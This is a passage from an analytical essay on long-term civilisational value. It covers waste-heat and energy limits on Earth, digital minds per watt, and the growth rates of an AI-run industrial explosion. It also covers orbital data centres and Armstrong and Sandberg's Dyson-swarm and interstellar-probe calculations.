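Fusion, fission and other non-solar sources escape this limit but run into another. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so if x is the added heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight:

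warming = present temperature × ((1 + x)^¼ − 1)

Temperature here is in kelvin, which counts from absolute zero. If non-solar power adds heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, x is 0.01 and the temperature rises by about a quarter of 1 per cent. That is a rise of 0.6 degrees from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, or 0.7 degrees from the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C). This would take 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, 60 times present use. Today's waste heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do.

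In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) apply the same balance to larger amounts of non-solar power. At 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, Earth would warm by 7 degrees, and they expect the heat stress to make much of the tropics unlivable for mammals. At 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, the warming would be 12 degrees, which they treat as the limit for human survival across the planet.

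The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54. The gap may be much wider for large amounts of heat. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations with today's carbon dioxide, making the Sun slightly less than a fifth brighter raises Earth's average temperature from 15°C to 65°C, whereas the formula gives a rise of about 13 degrees. Waste heat would not act exactly like extra sunlight, but the comparison suggests that people would have to stop increasing their energy use well before it reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts.

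Solar power has a milder version of the same problem. Sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway, so a collector adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Perfectly black collectors would add heat equal to about 30 per cent of the power they absorbed. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that such collectors could cover 40 per cent of Earth and gather 6.9 × 10¹⁶ watts before causing 12 degrees of warming.

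A civilisation could also shade the planet to make room for waste heat, but only up to a limit. At its present temperature, Earth radiates about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts whatever the source of the heat, so even a civilisation that replaced all sunlight with reactor power could use no more than that. A machine civilisation that did not care about the climate could let the planet warm and use more, although its computers would still need to shed their heat. Otherwise, exceeding the limit would mean moving power-hungry industry off the planet, which would begin a solar-system plateau.

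### From power to minds

For a biological population, food sets a lower limit than energy does. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that, at 2012 crop yields, existing farmland could feed 17 billion people if everyone ate a vegetarian diet and no food was wasted. Farming all the land on Earth could feed 180 billion. A human body needs only about 120 watts, so factories that made food from electricity could feed far more people, but the planet would be extremely crowded.

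Digital minds would need less space than humans and no farmland. Any estimate of how many a given amount of power could run depends on several assumptions, and is no more reliable than the least reliable of them.

These estimates depend on several assumptions. One is that all the power goes to computers. In practice, solar cells might turn a third of the light they absorb into electricity, which would divide every figure based on sunlight by three. Another is that 10¹⁶ operations per second can reproduce what a human brain does. That number is based on the synapse count behind the Dyson Spheres estimate and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. A third is that computers perform 10¹² operations per joule, which is a reasonable round figure for recent AI chips at the modest precision that AI systems use, including some allowance for cooling and other equipment.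 One brain-equivalent then needs 10,000 watts, about 500 times as much as a human brain.

Future computers should be more efficient, but physics sets a minimum on the energy ordinary computing uses. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *θ* releases at least *kθ* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is a guess, a computer can perform at most 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule, and a brain-equivalent could run on as little as 0.03 watts. The minimum would be lower for colder computers and for reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, although nobody has built a reversible computer that could do useful work on a large scale.

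| Power supply | Watts | Brain-equivalents with current chips | Brain-equivalents at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 billion | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Non-solar power that adds 1 per cent to Earth's heat | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 billion | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Non-solar power that warms Earth by 7 degrees before feedbacks | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 trillion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 12 trillion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
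| Whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

With current chips, all the energy humanity now uses would run fewer minds than there are people. The last two columns differ by a factor of about 350,000, so improvements in computing could matter more than any increase in power that Earth's climate would allow.

These are numbers of computations, and converting them to QALYs requires a further assumption that many philosophers reject. Philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could have experiences, and therefore welfare. Those who think it could don't agree on how to compare its welfare with a person's. An AI economy might also spend most of its computing power on systems that resemble a brain only in how much computation they do. If digital minds have no welfare, the table only measures how much thinking a civilisation could do, and vₑ depends on its people and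 animals.

The next table applies the steady state equation to several possible populations, using Tarsney's original p. Each person or brain-equivalent counts as one QALY a year.

| What Earth supports | QALYs a year | L beats N if nullifying events are rarer than one in |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's figure, roughly the present world | 6 billion | 83 million years |
| People fed by crops on all of Earth's land | 180 billion | 2.8 million years |
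| Digital minds on all absorbed sunlight, with current chips | 12 trillion | 42,000 years |
| Level that matches the cubic growth model's threshold | 67.5 trillion | 7,400 years |

If computers were about six times as efficient as current ones and used all the sunlight Earth absorbs, L would therefore do as well on a single planet as it does in Tarsney's model of a galaxy of human settlers. At the thermodynamic minimum, Earth alone would give L an expected yield of more than 8 valons a year, and L would overtake the health grant in about six weeks. But for a biological population, the case for L is weak even if people farm all the land, unless p is much larger than Tarsney assumes.

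### A solar-system plateau

Neither of Tarsney's main cases describes a civilisation that builds a Dyson swarm and then stops expanding, but his steady state equation can represent this outcome if vₑ stands for the value of the whole solar system.

Tarsney does not do this calculation, but he supplies the numbers for it. His Dyson Spheres estimate gives an average star 10²⁰ valons a year. At r = 0.01, the highest rate he considers plausible, the equation gives:

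EV(L) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10²⁰ / 0.01 = 2 × 10⁸ valons

So L is worth about 200 million times as much as the health grant, even though civilisation never leaves the solar system and a nullifying event occurs once a century on average. If the estimate should be 10²¹ valons, as his conversion from QALYs implies, the ratio is 2 billion. The length of Earth's future barely affects this result, because 99 per cent of the value arrives within 461 years.

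The answer holds under large changes to the engineering assumptions. A swarm that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would still make L worth 200 valons. With a complete swarm and current chips instead of the much better computers behind the Dyson Spheres estimate, L would be worth about 8 million. Delay matters more at such a high r. The calculation assumes the swarm is already running in 3022. If it took another 1,000 years, L would fall to about 9,000 valons, and after a delay of just over 1,900 years, L would no longer be worth more than N.

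Harry doubts that a large swarm could last very long, because its satellites would need constant steering and one collision could start a cascade of others. This would be a serious problem for a swarm meant to run for billions of years, but it matters less here because at r = 0.01 most of the value comes from the first century.

Almost all of the 200 million valons depends on counting digital minds. Harry mentions designs for rotating space habitats that would use the carbon in the asteroid belt and offer about 50 times Earth's land area. At the density of people on land today, they would house some 400 billion. With that population, L would be worth 0.00008 valons at r = 0.01 and would beat N only if nullifying events came less often than once in 1.25 million years. Tarsney's variant with 100 times today's value reasonably describes a solar system full of such habitats.

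If someone gives the digital version only a one-in-a-million chance of being both achievable and valuable, its expected value is still 200 valons. Tarsney's discussion of fanaticism is about this kind of reasoning. Excluding interstellar settlement does not remove the problem, because a very large payoff is already available around the Sun.

The solar-system plateau also changes what interstellar settlement would add. Suppose every settled star produces the same 10²⁰ valons a year as the solar system. At r = 0.01, settlement at a tenth of the speed of light would add about 110 million valons to the 200 million from home. At r = 0.0001, the solar system would give 20 billion, and the other stars would add about 550,000 times as much. A very fragile Dyson civilisation would therefore get most of its potential value from its home system, but a more robust one would lose nearly all of that value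 by staying there.

### Stagnation and population decline

It is more useful to reserve "stagnation" for an end to technological progress than to apply it, as people sometimes do, to any future without growth. Technological progress can end with or without a plateau. A civilisation limited to Earth's sunlight could keep improving its computers and so support more minds with the same power. One whose technology had stopped improving could still grow for a long time by building more of the solar collectors and robots it already had. Tarsney's flat line requires both technological progress and this physical growth to stop.

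Some slowdown seems certain eventually, because physics limits how efficient machines can be. The claim that progress will stop for good near its present level is more contentious. People usually make the easiest discoveries first, so keeping up the pace takes more and more researchers and equipment, and the number of human researchers cannot grow for ever. Governments might also agree to restrict dangerous research and succeed. But AI systems that could do research would remove the dependence on human numbers. Permanent stagnation would also have to hold everywhere, because a single society could end it by resuming progress, and there would be many chances for this over millions of years.

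Mullan and Haqq-Misra plot an illustrative future in which energy use levels off at about three times its present amount. They say they have no historical or physical reason for choosing that ceiling. Every physical limit discussed above is at least 19 times higher, so something else would have to stop a civilisation's growth there, such as a lack of useful inventions, political control or a decision not to grow.

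Population decline has a different shape from a plateau. If value falls by a constant fraction *d* every year, the steady state equation becomes, to a close approximation:

EV(L) = p × vₑ / (r + d)

The decline has the same effect on L as an increase in the rate of nullifying events. Suppose women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, below the roughly 2.1 needed to replace each generation. With 30 years between generations, the population would shrink by about 1.1 per cent a year. Even if r were zero, L would be only about a millionth of a valon. At that rate of decline, a population of 8 billion would shrink to a few people in about 2,000 years, so unending decline leads slowly to extinction and cannot be a steady state.

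Population may decline because birth rates have fallen as people have become richer and better educated, and nothing guarantees that they will settle at replacement level. World population growth has slowed considerably from about 2 per cent a year in the early 1970s. A decline might not be permanent, mainly because birth rates vary between groups. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that a group with slightly higher growth can come to make up most of the population within a few generations. A community of one million that grew by 1 per cent a year would reach 8 billion in about 900 years. This requires children to have large families as their parents did, and many do not.

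AI-run industry would weaken the link between population and the size of the economy. The population could fall for centuries while energy use rose, because robots would keep building more power stations and computers. Whether vₑ rose or fell would then depend on whether the machines had welfare and on how well the remaining people lived.

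## How fast AI-run industry could grow

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Ordinary economies cannot grow this fast because they run out of workers. A company can buy twice as many machines, but it needs people to run them, and people take about twenty years to grow up. If AI and robots could do that work too, industry could manufacture its own workforce. Production might then reach Earth's limits on sunlight and waste heat within decades, rather than the centuries it would take at present growth rates.

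### Three stages

Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, divides the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It presents the piece as a rough note with uncertain methods and conclusions.

AI would first direct human workers, because it is likely to master office work and research before it can handle objects well. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that software could follow their work and advise them as they did it. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning might triple the output of firms, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Office workers who had lost their jobs might also double the manual workforce. This would be a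 one-time gain, because the number of people would not keep growing.

In the next stage, robots build robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, rather than each robot copying itself. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways.

- American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they could replace their own capital in about two years. (Forethought prints billions instead of trillions.) Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
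- A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories and hurried construction would raise this to between one and two years, and savings on human planners and engineers might bring it back to about one.

Forethought's paper gives a doubling time of about a year in its main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

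Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the number of robots doubles once a year at first. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on, so any number of doublings would fit within six years. No physical process can keep that up, so the growth rate must level off at some point.

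Forethought uses biology to estimate the limit on growth. Small things are quicker to build, so the last stage would use tiny machines, perhaps at the scale of atoms. Fruit flies have brains and can double in number within days, and rats can do so in about six weeks, so Forethought considers a doubling time of days or weeks a reasonable limit. Epoch AI accepts the flies as proof that physical things can double that fast, but regards them as weak evidence about AI-run industry, which, unlike fruit flies, has to make computer chips.

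### Binder's input-output estimates

Forethought's calculation for manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. Many of these suppliers need more capital than factories do for each dollar of output. Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes the whole supply chain in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. An entry for aluminium, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. He also uses data on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out.

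If nobody consumes anything and all output goes into growth, the accounts must balance as follows:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the yearly output of each industry, A is the goods that production uses up, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, B is the stock of equipment that production requires, and g is the growth rate. In Binder's version, x covers 398 industries, and A, B and D are tables with 398 rows and 398 columns. He looks for the mix of industries that allows the highest g.

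Suppose an economy's only product is a machine, and 1,000 of these machines can make 1,000 more in a year. Production uses up 300 of the new machines as parts, and another 100 replace machines that have worn out. The remaining 600 add to the stock, so the growth rate, g, is 0.6 a year. With continuous compounding, the stock doubles in 0.693/g years, or about 14 months.

Binder's result for the United States is very similar. He uses tables from 2017 and assumes that machines can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay the same. He begins with free labour and adds other costs one at a time. His growth rates give these doubling times, in months:

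| Costs in the model | Factories keep their present hours | Factories run day and night, with normal stops | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction takes time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns.

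The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time at present working hours would still be just over two years, before counting the other costs. The share of output that people consume matters far more. It is now about four-fifths, partly because new factories would be useless without workers.

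The figures for energy look somewhat optimistic. Binder calculates that quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. If factories ran day and night, an economy powered only by solar panels and four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months, not counting construction delays. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

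The American economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Machinery is about 1 per cent of output now but would be 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change while keeping living standards at or above their present level. If half of output were invested and construction took six months, energy production would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With less investment and longer delays, the first doubling would still take less than seven years.

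Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change but assumes no new technology. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They can also return to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less equipment for each tonne of steel, which is a worthwhile trade-off when robot labour is cheap. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, if all output goes into growth. He expects smaller gains from better management than Forethought does, because he thinks AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between good and bad factories.

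### Energy payback time

Energy also limits growth. The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to generate the energy used to build it. If solar panels have a payback time of one year, an economy that runs on them cannot grow faster than 1 per year, which means doubling every 8.3 months, even if everything else takes no resources to make. With present solar technology, the payback time for American electricity would be about 1.6 years, including the supply chain. Power generation would then take longer to reproduce itself than any other industry.

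When Epoch AI looked for public estimates of how quickly AI labour could build a particular technology, the only example it could think of was Binder's design for a solar power system. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It would last one year instead of the usual twenty-five, because in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel would soon provide a negligible share of the supply, and the energy spent making it last longer would be wasted.

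A square metre of this film takes about 4.1 million joules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. Including cables, power converters, 1,000 kilometres of transmission line and batteries for the night raises that time to 10.4 days.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced little, so each panel has to carry a larger share of their energy cost. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give a total payback time of about 10.4 + 154g days. Growth cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so the maximum satisfies:

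g = 1 / (10.4 + 154g)

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction and processing delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Using today's kinds of factory instead of the lighter ones in the design would lengthen it to about a month.

If other industries kept their present methods and factories ran day and night, completely free energy would raise the whole economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from seven months to between five and six. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Robots and computer chips have even longer supply chains, and it is hard to work out from basic physics how fast their production could grow. Some of the design also needs testing. The AI model Claude sized the factories, and a battery catalyst that must last a year has so far lasted only hundreds of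 hours.

### How many doublings are left

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 8,700 times that rate, so human power use would match it after about 13 doublings. The Sun's total output is 19 trillion times present use, and matching that would take about 44 doublings.

| Doubling time | 13 doublings: sunlight reaching Earth | 44 doublings: the Sun's whole output |
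|---|---|---|
| 54 years (energy growth of 1.3 per cent a year, as in 2025) | 700 years | 2,400 years |
| 2 years | 26 years | 88 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 6 months | 6.5 years | 22 years |
| 16 days | 7 months | 2 years |

At anything like Binder's rates, industry would therefore have to stop growing or move much of its production into space within a few decades. Earth could not support even 13 doublings. If Binder's film covered all the land on Earth, it would supply about 6,000 terawatts, only eight doublings from now. Waste heat would limit reactors at a similar point.

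The last column is much more speculative because about 31 of the 44 doublings would have to happen away from Earth, with materials from asteroids, moons or planets. Tables of American industry in 2017 are a poor guide to industry in space. Sunlight is stronger and steadier there, but a factory on an asteroid has no air, water supply or nearby supplier of spare parts.

The exact speed of growth hardly matters for Tarsney's models, which start in the year 3022. Power use could reach the Sun's whole output by then if it grew by only about 3 per cent a year, doubling every 22 or 23 years. A solar-system plateau by 3022 therefore requires growth to continue after Earth is full, but not an industrial explosion. With an explosion, people alive today, rather than distant generations, would decide whether to keep growing beyond Earth.

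### Objections

Fast growth would use up the best ores first. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment for each tonne over the first several doublings. Because mining is a small part of the economy, worse ores would lower his estimate of the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. His solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, just over two doublings from now, and tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts. Industry could extract iodine from seawater and might find a design without caesium. Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, so electronics firms would have to use much less of both. Such shortages would probably force design changes before they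 stopped growth.

Tasks that machines cannot do could limit growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. When they freeze the set of automated tasks in their model, productivity growth drops sharply, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. Binder replies that workers could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

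That reply works well if the remaining task is one that most people can learn, but less well if the bottleneck is a machine that takes years to make. Several commenters on Binder's series suspect that advanced chips are such a case, because chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that building more factories at once can offset longer waits. He has not studied the chip industry in detail, so this remains one of the more important gaps in his argument.

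AI can think faster than people, but it cannot make a year-long durability test finish in a week. Forethought expects some kinds of research to speed up only after an industrial explosion has begun, because they depend on physical equipment. Slow experiments do not affect Binder's annual doubling, which assumes no research beyond what it takes to automate labour. They are a serious problem for the faster estimates, because thin solar film and atomic-scale machines would both need extensive testing, and engineers would have to find and fix unexpected failures. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from economic theory that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automated research might not.

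*Weak demand.* One commenter doubts that consumers would buy so much, asking who would want a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is a little over three doublings. Custom-built houses or round-the-clock personal care might add a few more. Other commenters reply that industry can grow without consumer demand, for instance if states are in an arms race or want to rebuild the world to suit an ideology. The first commenter considers these special cases, not how economies normally grow. This is at least partly right, because consumers might account for the first few doublings, but later ones would need some other buyer.

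*Regulation.* Governments could ban or slow an industrial explosion. American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres at the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Binder accepts that rules would cause delays but doubts that they could stop growth everywhere, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. His argument is stronger against a ban in one country than against a treaty between the few countries that can make advanced chips.

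Epoch AI points out that economic output can be a poor guide to technology. If the world economy became a hundred times larger, that figure alone would not show whether people had reached other stars. Epoch AI therefore calls for separate estimates of how hard particular technologies are to build, which few people have made. Such forecasts have sometimes succeeded, though Epoch AI admits that it chose its successful examples with hindsight. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Binder's estimate covers only solar power on Earth.

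Even if all the objections failed, that would show only that the growth rate is possible, not that it is likely. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder's growth rates depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any work a person can do. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, because there are many plausible counterarguments and the prediction applies models far outside the conditions in which they have worked.

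### The evidence in 2026

Little of the technology needed for AI-run industry exists yet. In August 2026 Binder wrote that researchers at leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But he thought current systems were not close to AGI, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but no group of factories can build more factories from ore without human workers.

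AI also uses a small share of the world's energy. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) cites forecasts that companies will build perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2030, which would be about half a per cent of the power humanity uses now.

The most ambitious current plans are for data centres in orbit, where satellites can get nearly constant sunlight. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, allowed the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for its Starmind project. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the application, with objections that included the risk of collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX must have the first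 satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the rest by November 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The company hopes to begin in 2028.

CBS News reports that SpaceX, in its application to the FCC, called its plan for a million orbital data center satellites a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses its star's entire output. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives a peak power of up to 250 kilowatts per satellite. A million satellites would produce at most 0.25 terawatts, a little over 1 per cent of the power humanity uses now. That output would have to double about 50 times to match the Sun's.

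Whether data centres in orbit make commercial sense depends mainly on the cost of launches. Forethought estimates that 1 gigawatt of computing over five years would cost about $38 billion in a data centre on the ground with a grid connection. In orbit, it would cost $48 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. The last two estimates also assume lighter equipment. Launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026. Cooling is less of a problem than many people assume, but nobody could replace broken chips, so operators would need about 40 per cent more launches and supporting hardware over the five years.

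Forethought thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a significant share of computing before 2030 but could host much of the new capacity built in the 2030s. Its forecast assumes that AI itself does not transform the economy first, and depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket becoming cheap to reuse. SpaceX had never caught the rocket's upper stage after a flight when Forethought published its estimates in May. It had done so by November, although the booster had exploded the day before the catch.

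Other analysts are less optimistic. The consultancy Bain estimates that a 100-megawatt constellation would now cost about 50 per cent more per kilowatt than a similar data centre on the ground. BCG, another consultancy, puts the cost of orbital data centres at 2.5 to 3 times that of ground-based ones and thinks they are unlikely to become competitive. A commenter on *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* argues that Forethought gives too little weight to the complexity of satellites, which need propulsion, navigation and communication systems as well as computers.

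Cheap launches alone would not start an industrial explosion in space. Factories on Earth would build all of Starmind's satellites and rockets would launch them, so the constellation could grow only as fast as factory output and launch capacity allowed. A Dyson swarm would need mines and factories in space that could build more of themselves.

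## Reaching other stars and the growth curve that follows

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm and use its power to send probes to millions or even billions of other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, worked out what humanity might manage in order to estimate how easily aliens could have reached Earth. The six hours in the title is how long the most energy-intensive version of the launch would take if it used all the swarm's power.

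Armstrong and Sandberg make two broad assumptions: that people will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help. The first assumption allows self-replicating machines, since bacteria and oak trees replicate themselves. The second allows projects of almost any size, because machines can build more machines. Armstrong and Sandberg expect AI and self-replicators at some point in the next few millennia, so they focus on what such machines could do and say little about when they will exist.

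### A swarm from Mercury

Mercury would supply the metal. It has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, and Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that half of this becomes reflectors. That is enough to cover a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun with nearly 4 kilograms of reflector per square metre, or a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Mirrors can be much thinner, so there is plenty of material.

Dismantling Mercury begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of the power goes into launching material into space, and the rest goes into reprocessing it or becomes waste heat. Machines turn the material into solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. Each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

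Growing from one square kilometre to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings, so the collecting area would double every seven months on average. That is similar to Binder's estimates for an economy on Earth that reinvests everything. But the Mercury calculation tracks only energy and a fixed delay. On its figures, a collector takes only days to gather enough energy to lift its replacement off the planet, so the five-year delay, which is a guess, determines how fast the collecting area grows. Nobody has designed the mines, smelters and factories that would have to meet it. Still, the sphere takes only about six cycles of mining and building, so even if each cycle took 50 years instead of five, it would be finished in roughly three centuries.

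### Launching and stopping a probe

A rocket that carries all its own fuel uses most of it to accelerate the rest of the fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore propose a fixed launcher, such as a long row of magnets, that stays at home. The probe still has to stop at the other end, and for that they give it a rocket. Its mass at launch is:

launch mass = final mass × e^(φ/u)

Here u is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg use 0.567 for a rocket that runs on antimatter, 0.084 for nuclear fusion and 0.040 for nuclear fission. The other term, φ, is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the probe's speed, also as a fraction of the speed of light. It almost equals that speed when the probe is slow, but grows without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light. Because φ/u is an exponent, a faster probe can need far more fuel.

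The final mass is that of the replicator, the part that lands and builds copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into trees that make more acorns, and 30 grams leaves room for an AI and some manipulator arms. The formula gives these launch masses for a replicator of that size:

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
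|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.036 kg | 0.099 kg | 0.38 kg |
| 50 per cent | 0.079 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80 per cent | 0.21 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99 per cent | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than the mass of Jupiter |

The first row applies the formula to Tarsney's settlement speed, and the other rows are Armstrong and Sandberg's. They choose fission for 50 per cent of light speed, fusion for 80 per cent and antimatter for 99 per cent. Fission probes could reach 116 million galaxies, fusion probes 762 million and antimatter probes 4.1 billion. If the swarm turned a third of the Sun's output into useful power and the launcher lost half of that, the fission launches would take about half an hour, the fusion launches six hours and the antimatter launches just over two hours.

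The fission rocket is the least convincing part of the plan. It has to extract 90 per cent of the energy in its uranium, and Armstrong and Sandberg say that current reactor designs could reach a little over half. At 50 per cent, the probe's mass would rise from 31 tonnes to 3,500 tonnes. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of fuel, about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235. Reflectors can lower this, but not to a few grams, so the reaction would stop long before the rocket had shrunk to 30 grams. With 50 kilograms left, the rocket would still be moving at more than a quarter of the speed of light.

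Slower probes avoid most of these problems. At a tenth of the speed of light, the same loss of efficiency only raises the launch mass from 0.38 to 0.9 kilograms. A slow probe can also carry a much heavier replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg take their upper limit of 500 tonnes from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that needed only basic AI. A fusion probe that could slow such a machine to a stop from a tenth of the speed of light would have a mass of about 1,640 tonnes. Launching one at every star in the Milky Way would take 27 days of the swarm's power.

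The launcher is a bigger problem. Accelerating at 1,000 times Earth's gravity, the probe would need a track 46 million kilometres long, nearly a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams could push the probe instead, or it could carry fuel for both speeding up and slowing down, which would raise its mass to about 5,400 tonnes.

| Step | What physics or nature already shows | What nobody has built |
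|---|---|---|
| Dyson swarm | The Sun's output, Mercury's mass and the energy needed to lift it | Mines and factories on Mercury that run and multiply without people |
| Launch | The energy a probe needs to reach a given speed | A launcher that gets anywhere near a tenth of the speed of light |
| Braking | The energy in nuclear fuel and antimatter, and the rocket formula | A fission, fusion or antimatter rocket for travel between stars |
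| Replication | Living things copy themselves from raw materials | A machine that does so from the rock of an asteroid |

### What AI removes and what it leaves

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a spaceship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe. But it would weigh thousands of tonnes, could accelerate only gently and might have serious social problems on the way. AI would remove the need for a crew and for their air, food and living space. It could also deal with surprises at the destination. A probe 10 light years away would wait 20 years for a reply from Earth, so it would have to make its own decisions.

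The AI might add little weight to a probe. DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect the software and blueprints to fit into a few grams at such densities. But the probe must also run the software, which is harder than storing it because today's most capable AI systems run on racks of chips.

AI does not remove the danger that dust poses to fast probes. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of one and a half billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that this is about as much as a probe could survive. If the expected number of fatal hits on a journey is x, a probe's chance of avoiding them all is e⁻ˣ, so a civilisation must send about eˣ probes for one to arrive. For the furthest galaxies x is about 3.4, which means 31 probes, and they round this up to 40. They allow two per galaxy at the lower speeds.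 If there were ten times as much dust, x would be 34 and a civilisation would have to send hundreds of trillions of probes to each of the furthest galaxies.

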